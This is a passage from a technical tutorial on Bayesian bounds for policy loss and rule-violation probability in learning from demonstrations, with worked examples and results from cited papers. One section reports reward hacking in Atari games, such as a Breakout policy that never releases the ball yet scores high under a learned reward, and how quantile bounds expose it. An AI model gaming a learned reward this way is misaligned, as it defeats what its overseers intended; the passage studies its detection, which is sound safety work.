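The largest sampled loss would be a very cautious bound, and it would tend to grow as the sampler ran longer. Brown and Niekum instead bound the value at risk, which is the α-quantile of the loss. When α is 0.95, the loss stays below this value with 95% posterior probability.

To estimate this level from 1,000 samples, the engineer sorts the losses from smallest to largest and picks one slightly past the 950th. The 950th itself would be too low in about half of all runs, because a finite sample may contain too few bad rewards.

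Each sampled loss falls below the true quantile with probability α. If the N samples are independent, the number that do so has a binomial distribution with mean Nα and standard deviation √(Nα(1−α)). The kth smallest loss is high enough if fewer than k samples fall below the quantile. Brown and Niekum approximate the binomial by a normal distribution and choose

k = ⌈ Nα + z·√(Nα(1−α)) − ½ ⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and z depends on the desired confidence, 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the mean is 950 and the standard deviation is 6.9, so

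k = ⌈ 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 ⌉ = 961

The bound is the 961st smallest loss, but the approximation slightly overstates the confidence in it. Under the exact binomial formula, which Trinh and colleagues give, the 961st loss has a confidence of about 94%, and the 962nd is needed to reach 95%. The difference rarely matters, because neighbouring losses are usually close together.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, but it needs at least 59 samples to give a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95 quantile of the loss. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that every sampled loss falls below that quantile, so even the largest isn't a valid bound. For the 0.99 quantile, the minimum is 299 samples.

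The samples in a Markov chain are also not independent. If 1,000 samples contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the formula should use N = 100, which gives the 99th of 100 losses. That corresponds to roughly the 990th of the original 1,000 losses, not the 961st. Brown and Niekum reduced this problem by running their chain for 10,000 steps, discarding the first 100 and keeping every 20th sample from the rest. This leaves about 495 samples, so their 0.95 bound is the 478th smallest loss.

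### What the two probabilities mean

The quantile level α describes uncertainty about the reward. At α = 0.95, the engineer accepts a 5% posterior probability that the policy loses more than the value at risk under the true reward. Only better information, such as more demonstrations, can lower the value at risk without raising that probability.

The confidence 1 − δ describes sampling error, which the engineer can reduce by running the sampler longer. With 100,000 independent samples, the formula selects the 95,113th loss, so the allowance for sampling error shrinks from 1.1 percentage points to 0.1, while the 5% risk from not knowing the reward stays the same.

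If the prior and likelihood are correct, the true reward is effectively one more draw from the posterior. The true loss is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 positions among the 1,000 sampled losses, so it falls at or below the 961st smallest with probability 961/1,001, or about 96%. Multiplying the two probabilities would therefore be a mistake.

An engineer can also choose an acceptable loss and ask how likely the policy is to stay within it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines its goal as a policy whose loss is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. In that paper, δ refers to uncertainty about the reward, whereas Brown and Niekum use δ for sampling error.

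### Results on random grids

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The demonstrators acted optimally for 100 steps at a time, and the likelihood used an inverse temperature of 100 to reflect their optimality. In one experiment, they evaluated a policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which is designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts. The table gives the average bounds, with an older bound by Syed and Schapire (2008) for comparison.

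| Bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of grids where the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99 quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy on these grids can lose more than 10, so the older bound provides no information even after nine demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which their own method reaches with one. Their formula for the older bound gives about 11,800 with the settings they state, but either number is more than a human teacher is likely to supply. Trinh and colleagues made a similar comparison using losses relative to a random policy. The older bounds required between 64,963 and 3.7 million demonstrations, depending on the target and the formula.

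The older bounds need so much data because they assume much less. They use a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average over the demonstrations can be from its true value, and they hold for every possible reward. The Bayesian bound gives little weight to rewards that would make the demonstrated actions unlikely, and it uses the environment's dynamics to determine what else the demonstrator could have done. But the Bayesian bound is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the demonstrator.

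Brown and Niekum tested their procedure under favourable conditions. They drew the true weights at random from the same set over which their prior was uniform, and they used an inverse temperature that suited the perfect demonstrators. The 98% success rate therefore shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. When they assumed that careless demonstrators were more reliable than they were, the bounds were often too low.

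They also tested the bound on bad policies, which they made by replacing the optimal action with a worse one in up to 64 of each grid's 81 states. After one demonstration, the 0.95 bound held less often as the number of errors grew, while the 0.99 bound remained reliable. After nine demonstrations, the bounds held on more than 95% of the grids even for policies that were wrong in over three quarters of the states.

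Brown and Niekum removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because frequent pairs had too much influence on the likelihood. Removing them also discards the evidence that consistent behaviour gives about constraints. In the three-routes problem, ten trips by route B would count as one, so the probability that A's cell is forbidden would stay at 0.89 instead of rising almost to 1.

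### Ranking three drivers

In a second experiment, a simulated car drove down a three-lane highway, faster than the surrounding traffic, and could leave the road on either side. The reward had six features: one for each of the three lanes, one for each of the two off-road areas, and one for collisions. Brown and Niekum gave the sampler a single demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road.

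They then evaluated three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, one stayed on the road and ignored other cars, and one stayed on the road and tried to hit them. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior (0.95 quantile) | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
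| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound is the largest difference between the policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's, and it doesn't use a posterior. Since the weights' absolute values sum to 1, the most damaging reward puts all its weight on the feature with that difference. The safe driver looks worst under this bound because it spends much more time in the right-hand lane than the demonstrator did. The driver that ignores traffic looks best because it uses the lanes much as the demonstrator did and collisions take up only a small share of its time.

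The posterior bounds rank the policies correctly, but the bound is 0.85 for the driver that never hits anything and only 1.09 for the driver that ignores traffic. An engineer who would accept a loss of up to 1.1 would approve both, and could not tell from the bounds that one of them hits cars.

Policy loss combines everything the demonstrator might care about into one number. The safe driver's bound has to allow for the possibility that the demonstrator dislikes the right-hand lane, while the bound for the driver that ignores traffic has to allow for collisions being very bad. The demonstration shows that collisions are undesirable but leaves their exact weight uncertain. Since the absolute values of the weights have a fixed sum, a sampled reward with strong lane preferences has less weight left for collisions. If avoiding collisions is a rule rather than one preference among several, the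 engineer needs a separate bound on how often the policy breaks it.

### Bounding the return instead of the loss

Computing a policy's loss requires the best policy for every sampled reward. A sampler that learns from demonstrations has to find these policies anyway to evaluate the likelihood, but Bayesian REX doesn't. In the Atari games that Brown and colleagues used, finding the best policy for one sample takes more than ten hours, so 10,000 samples would take over 11 years on one machine.

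Brown and colleagues therefore put a lower bound on the policy's return, which doesn't involve the best policy. They run the policy 100 times and average the summed features to estimate its feature counts, which give its return under every sampled reward. They take the fifth percentile of these returns as the bound, without an extra allowance for sampling error.

Brown and colleagues used this to look for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what the person wanted. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A policy that never releases the ball scores nothing but can keep the game going for thousands of steps. They compared this policy with four policies saved at successive stages of training on the true score, and with one trained on the most probable sampled reward.

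| Policy | Mean predicted return | Fifth percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Training stage 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 15.8 |
| Training stage 3 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 27.7 |
| Training stage 4 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

A policy that does nothing looks about three times as good as the best of the four training stages when judged by mean return, but its fifth percentile falls between those of the first two stages. The fifth-percentile bound therefore reveals most of the problem, although it still ranks the do-nothing policy, which scores zero, slightly above one that scores 1.9.

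The same bound rejects the best policy in the table, which scored 401 but had a bound of −370.2. The demonstrations never scored more than 32, so they contained little evidence about whether breaking the upper rows of bricks was good or bad, and some sampled rewards penalised it heavily. A low bound may mean that a policy is bad, or only that it does things the demonstrations don't cover.

Brown and colleagues then added one trajectory from this policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from the policy that does nothing, ranked below them. The fifth percentile changed to 289.1 for the first policy and −13.5 for the one that does nothing.

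Results for the policy that does nothing varied between games. In Beam Rider, it had the highest mean return, 102.5, but its fifth percentile was −1,557.1, so the bound identified it as risky. Its bound was also lower than those of all four training stages in Enduro and Space Invaders. But in Seaquest its bound was 842.5, while none of the four training stages exceeded 25.4. Almost every sampled reward was wrong in the same way, so using a low percentile did not guard against the error. Adding one ranked trajectory of doing nothing reduced the bound to −578.2.

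Long games probably caused much of this problem. If a learned reward gives a small bonus at every step, a policy that survives for 99,994 steps accumulates a large return without achieving anything. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing received a higher bound than one who shot some of the aliens and scored 315, because the game spent hiding lasted longer. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the person who shot aliens received the higher bound.

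Two ways of estimating uncertainty with less computation also failed in some games. A group of five separately trained networks correctly rejected a policy of doing nothing in Seaquest, but in Beam Rider it gave the best training stage a smaller bound than the worst stage. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network, gave doing nothing in Breakout a bound of 3,912.4, compared with 28.5 for the best training stage.

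A bound on return is also harder to interpret on its own than a bound on loss, since zero loss always means that the policy is optimal. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an earlier version of the Atari work, Brown and Niekum (2019) note that the true scale of the reward is unknown and that the results are most useful for comparing policies.

Researchers now apply similar methods to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over reward weights from preferences between a model's outputs. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) discusses methods that train a model to do well on the lower quantiles of an uncertain reward.

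### What the bounds assume

Both bounds require a good sample from the right posterior. The features must include everything the demonstrator cares about, and the chain must run long enough to explore the plausible rewards. The model of the demonstrator, or of the person who ranked the trajectories, must also be accurate. The calculations also use three properties of rewards that constraints may lack.

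- The return is linear in the weights. Penalties keep this property, but the probability of entering a forbidden set at least once needs its own calculation. Brown and Niekum point out that any loss that depends on a reward and a policy can replace policy loss in their procedure, so the sorting step would still work.

- The weights have a bounded scale, which a penalty may lack. Suppose a demonstrator takes route B a hundred times, and the observer knows that the cells on B and C are harmless. With a uniform prior on A's penalty from 0 to 100, the 0.95 quantile of the loss from taking route A is about 93. If the prior extends to 1,000, the quantile is about 948, although the demonstrations are the same.

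- The engineer can compute a best policy for every sample. This is usually possible on a small grid, where the bound on loss is practical, but not in an Atari game. With forbidden sets, there is the further difficulty that some samples may leave no permitted policy at all. If a new task offered only routes A and C, every sampled set that contained both cells would rule out both routes, and the loss under that sample would be undefined.

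## Bounding the probability of a violation

Brown and Niekum's procedure computes a policy's loss under each sampled reward and reports a high quantile of those losses. When the reward is known but the forbidden set isn't, the procedure favours policies that break the rule if it is adapted to sample forbidden sets and measure how much nominal reward the policy gives up under each one.

### Why policy loss fails

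In the three-routes problem, after one observed trip by route B, the probability that A's cell is forbidden is 0.89. The table gives each route's loss in nominal reward relative to the best permitted route.

| Route | Loss if A's cell is forbidden (0.89) | Loss if A's cell is permitted (0.11) | 0.95 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 − 10 = −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 2 |

By this measure, route A is the better choice and route B looks risky, even though A probably breaks a rule and B is certainly permitted. More evidence makes the problem worse, because after ten trips along route B, A's cell is almost certainly forbidden, yet A's bound falls to −2.

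When only the reward is unknown, policy loss can't be negative, because the policy under evaluation is one of the candidates for the best policy. A policy that breaks a hard constraint is not a candidate, and it can earn more reward than any policy that satisfies the constraint, so its loss can be negative. Rounding negative losses up to zero doesn't help, because route A would then have zero loss under every sample.

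The engineer could instead assign a penalty w to each violation. Route A is then worth 10 − w when its cell is forbidden, so its loss in that case is 8 − (10 − w) = w − 2. This case has a probability of 0.89, so the 0.95 bound is also w − 2 for any penalty above 2. Penalties of 3, 10 and 100 give bounds of 1, 8 and 98. Route B's bound is still 2, so A looks better at any penalty below 4 and worse above 4. The bound only reflects the penalty that the engineer assumed. Inferring the penalty from the demonstrations doesn't solve this, because they contain little information about its size.

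Another option is to drop the reward and take the value at risk of the violation itself, scored as 1 if the policy breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The value at risk, here the 0.95 quantile of this score, is 0 when the probability of a violation is at most 5% and 1 when it is higher, so it is the same for a policy with a 6% chance of breaking the rule as for one with an 89% chance.

A quantile is more informative if feasibility is a matter of degree. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a lane change, where feasibility is the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. They use a neural network to fit a Beta distribution over this fraction and take a low quantile instead of the mean. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the second corresponds to about ten times as much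 data. At 90% confidence, the fraction is at least 0.77 under the first and at least 0.86 under the second. Subramanian and colleagues point out that earlier Bayesian methods returned the mean, which doesn't show this difference.

This approach doesn't help with a rule that is absolute but unknown to the engineer. If everyone else knows whether a cell is forbidden, the fraction who would approve of entering it is 0 or 1, and so is its quantile. The confidence level also applies to one trajectory at a time, not to all the trajectories that a policy might produce.

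### Reporting violations and reward loss separately

The engineer can avoid these problems by reporting the violation probability and, separately, a bound on the loss in nominal reward that counts only the cases in which the policy keeps the rule.

| Route | Violation probability | 0.95 bound on reward loss when the route is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.51 | 5 |

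Route B is better than route C on both counts. Choosing between A and B requires deciding how much risk of a violation is acceptable, and that decision is now explicit rather than implied by an assumed penalty for violations.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, make a similar argument for control problems with a known constraint. The usual approach minimises the average cost of all trajectories while keeping the probability of safety above some level. Unsafe trajectories often have low costs, so the resulting policy lowers the average by failing as often as the limit allows. They argue that the average should exclude unsafe trajectories, because the battery usage of a crashed quadcopter, for example, doesn't matter.

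In one of their examples, an agent can do nothing, which costs 0 and is always unsafe, or make an attempt, which costs 1 and is safe half the time. It must be safe at least 25% of the time. The policy with the lowest expected cost makes the attempt half the time, although always making it would double the probability of safety. If cost is averaged over safe trajectories only, the two policies are equally good, because every safe trajectory costs 1. Averaging this way therefore removes the incentive to fail, but it doesn't reward safety above the required level.

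They also simulated a delivery robot that had to arrive safely with a probability of 0.6. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Over 1,000 simulations, successful deliveries had an average cost of 21.8 under this policy, compared with 19.7 under a policy designed to minimise the cost of successful deliveries only.

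When the policy or the environment is random, the engineer can average the nominal reward over the simulated trajectories that avoid a sampled forbidden set. The reward loss is the return of the best policy that never enters the set, minus this average. It can still be negative. Suppose a path along a cliff earns 10 when the agent doesn't fall, but the agent falls half the time, and the best safe path earns 8. The reward loss is then -2, because the average excludes the falls. The reward loss is therefore meaningful only for a policy whose violation probability is acceptable.

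### Estimating the violation probability

Let q(C) be the probability that a trajectory of policy π enters the forbidden set C at least once. The violation probability averages this over the constraint posterior:

P(violation) = Σ_C P(C | D) · q(C)

The sum has too many terms to calculate directly on all but the smallest grids, but the engineer can estimate it from samples:

1. Simulate the policy many times and store the states and actions of each trajectory.
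2. Take a large number of forbidden sets from the sampler.
3. Check every trajectory against every set, and record whether it enters the set at least once.
4. Divide the number of violations by the number of checks.

One batch of simulations is enough, because the policy behaves the same way whichever forbidden set is the true one. Estimating the violation probability therefore takes much less computation than estimating policy loss, which requires a new best policy for every sample. But if the policy reacts to the constraint while it is running, the engineer has to simulate it separately for each sampled set. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) describes robots that do this by replanning after they bump into something.

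The procedure needs all the sampled constraint sets. Papadimitriou and Brown's PBICRL returns only the most probable constraint, so an engineer who uses it has to save the samples as the chain runs.

The estimate has a sampling error, which is easiest to bound if the engineer pairs each trajectory with a different forbidden set. With n independent pairs, the number of violations has a binomial distribution. If the true violation probability is p, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

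p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the engineer finds no violations in 1,000 independent pairs, the upper limit is therefore 0.3%. With three violations, the limit would be about 0.8%. To show that the probability is below 0.01%, the engineer would need about 30,000 pairs without a violation.

If 1,000 successive forbidden sets from a Markov chain carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, finding no violations gives an upper limit of about 3%. Checking every trajectory against every set doesn't make the checks independent either. A thousand trajectories and a thousand sets make a million pairs, but in a deterministic world a deterministic policy starting from one state always produces the same trajectory. The million checks are then the same thousand checks repeated a thousand times, and the limit is still 0.3% even if the sets are independent.

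On a small grid, the engineer can calculate q(C) exactly instead of simulating. Let u(s) be the probability of entering C at some point when starting from state s. It equals 1 inside C and 0 once the trip has ended safely. Everywhere else it satisfies

u(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) u(s′)

For a 9 × 9 grid with state constraints, this is a system of at most 81 linear equations for each sampled set, if every trip eventually ends. The equations treat a violation as permanent, so re-entering the forbidden set doesn't count twice. Schmid and colleagues do the same by adding a state the agent can never leave, or a variable that records whether the agent has ever been unsafe.

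A policy can have a high violation probability even when the demonstrations contain no evidence against it. Suppose a path crosses ten cells that the demonstrations give no information about, and each has an independent prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden. The violation probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and it comes entirely from the prior. Halving each cell's prior probability would reduce it to about 40%.

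### Uncertainty about constraints, trajectories and samples

The violation probability combines uncertainty about the rule with randomness in the trajectory, so two policies can have the same violation probability for different reasons. For example, on every trip, one policy might cross a cell that has a 5% probability of being forbidden. Another might enter a cell that is certainly forbidden, but only on 5% of its trips. Both have a 5% probability of a violation on a single trip and an expected five violations in 100 trips.

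Over those 100 trips, however, the policy that always crosses the uncertain cell has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, in which case it breaks it on every trip. The policy that slips has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of breaking the rule at least once. Asking someone who knows the rule would establish whether the uncertain cell is forbidden, but it wouldn't prevent slips, which would take better control or a different route. Because the probability of a violation depends on the number of trips, an engineer should state how many trips it covers and estimate the probability by simulating that many for each sampled constraint set.

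Reporting how q(C) varies across the posterior is also useful. For the policy that crosses the uncertain cell, q(C) is 0 under 95% of the sampled sets and 1 under the rest. For the policy that slips, it is 0.05 under all of them. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* points out that a policy can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero in random environments, so intermediate values are common there.

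Brown and Niekum's sorting step works for q(C) because q(C) is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. With 1,000 independently sampled forbidden sets, the engineer calculates q(C) for each, sorts the results and takes the 962nd smallest. If that value is 0.02, the engineer can say, with 95% confidence in the sampling, that there is at least a 95% posterior probability that the policy breaks the rule on no more than 2% of trips.

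As in the bound on policy loss, one of the 95% figures describes uncertainty about the rule and the other describes sampling error. The 2% is a third kind of probability, the frequency of violations over repeated trips under a fixed rule.

The statement also implies a limit on the overall violation probability. In the worst case, the policy breaks the rule on 2% of trips under 95% of the posterior and on every trip under the remaining 5%. This gives 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1, or 6.9%.

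### Why safe cells don't add up to a safe path

The probability that a path breaks the rule depends on how the cells it crosses are related, as well as on each cell's average probability of being forbidden. A planner that only avoids cells above 5% ignores these relationships, so it would allow a path across 20 cells at exactly 5% each, regardless of how likely the whole path is to break the rule.

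| Relationship between the 20 cells | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| All are forbidden or none is | 5% |
| Each is forbidden independently | 64% |
| Exactly one is forbidden | 100% |

Cells inside one large obstacle are close to the first case. The last case can arise when the engineer knows that a barrier crosses the road but doesn't know where. Each cell then looks fairly safe, but the path is certain to hit the barrier.

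Adding up the probabilities gives the union bound, an upper limit that is valid however the cells are related. For 20 cells at 5% each, it is 100%. To guarantee that the whole path stays below 5%, a planner that only checks single cells would have to reject any cell with a probability above 0.25%, which would rule out many paths that are safe enough. Multiplying the cells' average feasibilities is no better, because it assumes that the cells are independent and so always gives a 64% probability of a violation.

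Checking whole paths against whole forbidden sets avoids the problem, since each sample preserves the relationships between cells. Chou and colleagues use the same principle for obstacles whose position and size are uncertain. They assume that every constraint consistent with the demonstrations explains them equally well, and define the probability that a path is safe as the total posterior probability of the constraints that the whole path satisfies. When the obstacles are boxes and the prior is simple, their planner can enforce a limit on this probability without sampling. For more complex constraints they use samples, but warn that the resulting plan may not meet the safety requirement.

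They also show that a planner can move far more than necessary when it ignores the relationships between places. In one experiment, a robot arm had to move from below a shelf to above it. Their method moved the arm's joints by a total of 8.19 radians, while a simpler planner, which took the shortest path not yet known to be blocked, needed 143.31 radians. After each collision, the simpler planner removed only the movement that had failed, although hitting one part of the shelf is evidence that nearby movements will fail too.

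A Gaussian process can represent these relationships in a continuous space. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) learns a function that is positive where the constraint forbids the robot to go. For a path with K points, the process gives a K-dimensional Gaussian distribution over the function's values at those points, including the correlations between them. The probability that the path is safe is the probability that all K values are at or below zero.

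They compared the learned constraint with the true one for a simulated car on hilly ground, using nine demonstrations. When they classified each point by the function's mean, they wrongly marked 1.7% of points as safe and 0.4% as unsafe. Adding a safety margin of two standard deviations at each point reduced the share wrongly marked safe to 0.07% but increased the share wrongly marked unsafe to 65%. Their planner instead uses the joint probability for the whole path. With a required safety probability of 0.9, it produced five plans, all of which satisfied the true constraint. By the formula above, five successes only show that the failure rate is probably below 45%, which is weak evidence that the stated probability was accurate.

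### Using the expected number of violations

The violation probability isn't linear in the feature counts, but the expected number of violations is. If n(s) is the expected number of visits that a policy makes to state s, without discounting, then

P(violation) ≤ E[number of violations] = Σ_s P(s ∈ C | D) · n(s)

The inequality holds because every trajectory with a violation contains at least one, so there are at least as many violations as trajectories that contain them. A limit on the violation probability is hard to plan with, so control researchers use the inequality to replace it with a limit on a sum, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

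The right-hand side depends only on the probability for each cell and the policy's visit counts, so any tool for linear rewards can calculate it. If the result is 0.01, the violation probability is at most 1%, regardless of how the cells are related. If the result is large, the policy may still be safe enough. For example, a robot that stays in a forbidden area for 50 steps on 1% of its trips has an expected count of 0.5, but its violation probability is only 1%. An engineer can therefore quickly approve policies with a low expected count and check the rest against the sampled sets.

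Most reinforcement learning software discounts future rewards, but a discounted count of violations is not a valid upper limit on the probability of a violation. With γ = 0.95, a violation at step 100 adds only 0.006 to the count, so a policy that always breaks the rule once, at that step, would appear to have a violation probability below 1%. If trips have a known maximum length of T steps after the start, the engineer can correct this by dividing the discounted count by γᵀ, which makes it at least as large as the undiscounted count.

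Averaging over time has a similar effect. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability that a whole trajectory is safe with the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over the trajectory. A policy that breaks the rule once in every 100-step trajectory is safe 99% of the time by this measure, so it meets a 95% requirement even though none of its trajectories is safe. The paper describes the averaged condition as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

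A stricter budget makes the condition sufficient. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose step costs that keep the violation probability below a chosen limit δ. For a trajectory with T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to an unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to a safe one, and requires the expected total cost to be at most zero. The δ/(T + 1) subtracted at each step adds up to δ over the trajectory, so this is equivalent to requiring the expected number of violations to be at most δ. With 100 steps and a limit of 5%, an unsafe step has a cost of 0.9995 and a safe one has a cost of −0.0005.

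With discounting, the credit must be smaller for the guarantee to hold exactly. At γ = 0.99, the paper's formula reduces it from 0.0005 to about 0.0003, which makes the constraint more cautious. The budget can also rule out policies that satisfy the original limit, because it counts repeated violations on the same trip.

### Cumulative costs

If the true constraint is a budget on an expected cost, Brown and Niekum's bound applies with little change. For each sampled cost function, the engineer multiplies the cost weights by the policy's feature counts to get the expected total cost. When 1,000 of these totals are sorted from lowest to highest, the 962nd is an upper bound on the 0.95 quantile, with 95% confidence in the sampling. If this bound is within the budget, the policy complies with a posterior probability of at least 95%, at the same confidence. The engineer doesn't have to find the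 best policy for each sample, because each total is compared with the budget and not with another policy's total.

As before, the engineer must know the budget or fix it by convention. If the sampler returns a different budget with each cost function, the engineer should divide each total by its own budget and compare the result with 1.

Suppose a delivery policy crosses a lawn 0.3 times per trip on average, the budget is 1, and the 962nd smallest sampled cost of a crossing is 3.2. The bound on the expected total cost is 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96, so the policy passes. Because the total is linear in the number of crossings, any policy that averages up to about 0.31 crossings per trip would also pass, if lawns are the only source of cost.

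With several sources of cost, the engineer has to calculate the quantile separately for each policy. Suppose one policy exceeds the budget by a large amount under 4% of the sampled cost functions, and another does so under a different 4%, so each complies with a probability of 96%. If the driver tosses a coin before each trip to choose between them, the average cost can exceed the budget under both groups of samples, in which case the probability of compliance falls to 92%.

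This is consistent with Lindner and colleagues' proof that any mixture of safe policies is safe, because their result applies to policies that are all safe under the same true cost function. Two policies that are each probably safe may be unsafe under different cost functions, and a mixture of them can be unsafe under both.

### Bayesian and frequentist guarantees

A Bayesian bound limits the probability of a violation given the demonstrations that the engineer has. It relies on the prior and the model of the demonstrator. Under a frequentist guarantee, a procedure repeated many times with new data would approve an unsafe policy at most a fraction δ of the time, whatever the true constraint is. The guarantee doesn't require a prior, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular approved policy is unsafe.

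The two can be far apart for route C. Suppose each cell has a prior probability of 0.04 of being forbidden, and the engineer approves any route with a violation probability below 5%. After one trip by route B, the probability that C's cell is forbidden is 4.1%, so the engineer approves C. The demonstrator never takes C if its cell is forbidden, and almost never takes it even if the cell is permitted, as long as A is available. If the cell is forbidden, the engineer would therefore approve C in nearly every repetition, and each approval would be wrong.

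The Bayesian statement is still correct if the prior is correct, because C's cell is forbidden in only about 4% of such problems. A frequentist guarantee must also hold within that 4%. The demonstrations look almost the same whether or not the cell is forbidden, so a procedure that rarely approves C when the cell is forbidden must also rarely approve C when the cell is permitted.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, provide a frequentist guarantee for language models. They use human comparisons to train one model that scores how helpful an answer is and another that scores how harmful it is. They treat the average harm score as a cost with a limit, usually zero. Their guarantee has the form

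Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, alg(D) is the language model that the procedure returns, and g is its average cost minus the limit. The probability is over possible datasets.

The procedure divides the prompts into two groups. It uses one group to train a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint. It then measures the cost of the candidate's answers to the other group of m prompts and calculates an upper limit on the average:

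U = mean + t·s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If U is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 3 and δ = 0.1, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.06. A candidate with an average cost of −0.10 would pass a limit of zero, and one with −0.05 would not.

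In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. The trials resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Even if they had been, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, only just below the permitted 10%. In one run at each of five limits, an earlier method without the safety test returned an unsafe model at the two strictest limits, while the new procedure returned a safe model at all five.

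The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent, that users will send the same kinds of prompts, and that the average cost over the test prompts is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples. It also takes the learned harm score as given, so the guarantee covers errors from testing a limited number of prompts but not errors in the score, which correspond to uncertainty about the constraint.

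The harm score also has an arbitrary zero point. Chittepu and colleagues train it only on comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change the fit, but it could make a model that passed the test fail it. Because the limit applies to the average score, it permits some very harmful answers. If 5% of answers score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.45.

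When the constraint is a forbidden set, the engineer can avoid both problems by asking someone who knows the rule to label simulated trajectories from the policy. If none of 1,000 independent trajectories breaks the rule, the upper limit on the violation rate is again 0.3% at 95% confidence, but it now applies to the true rule instead of an average over the posterior. This limit depends on the simulator and the labels, not on a prior or a model of the demonstrator.

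The engineer has to choose the policy before running this test. Suppose 20 policies each break the rule on 0.3% of trips. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if the engineer tests all 20, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. This is why Chittepu and colleagues keep the test prompts separate and test only one candidate.

Demonstrations alone can also support a frequentist guarantee if the engineer accepts a narrow choice of policies. Lindner and colleagues restrict new policies to mixtures of the demonstrated ones, which must all be safe, and estimate each demonstrator's feature counts from recorded trajectories. With enough trajectories, the probability that a policy in the estimated set exceeds any budget by more than ε is below δ. For 10 features, 2 budgets, 20 demonstrators, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula requires about 33,000 trajectories from each demonstrator.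 The guarantee needs no prior and no assumption that the demonstrators are good at earning reward. In the three-routes problem, however, the engineer could use it to approve only route B.

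## Choosing a policy from the constraint posterior

An engineer can use the bounds on policy loss and violation probability to evaluate an existing policy. Choosing a policy requires a rule for turning thousands of sampled rewards or constraints into a single plan. Averaging the samples and planning for the average works well when the unknown is a reward, but not when it is a forbidden set, and the alternative rules can produce different routes.

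### Why the mean works for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the posterior-mean reward minimises expected policy loss. Write w̄ for the posterior mean of the weights. Then

E[ L(w) ] = E[ max over π′ of w·μ(π′) ] − E[ w·μ(π) ] = constant − w̄·μ(π)

The first term is the same whichever policy π the engineer chooses. In the second, μ(π) doesn't depend on w, so the expectation applies to w alone. Minimising the expected loss therefore means maximising w̄·μ(π), which is an ordinary planning problem with the reward w̄.

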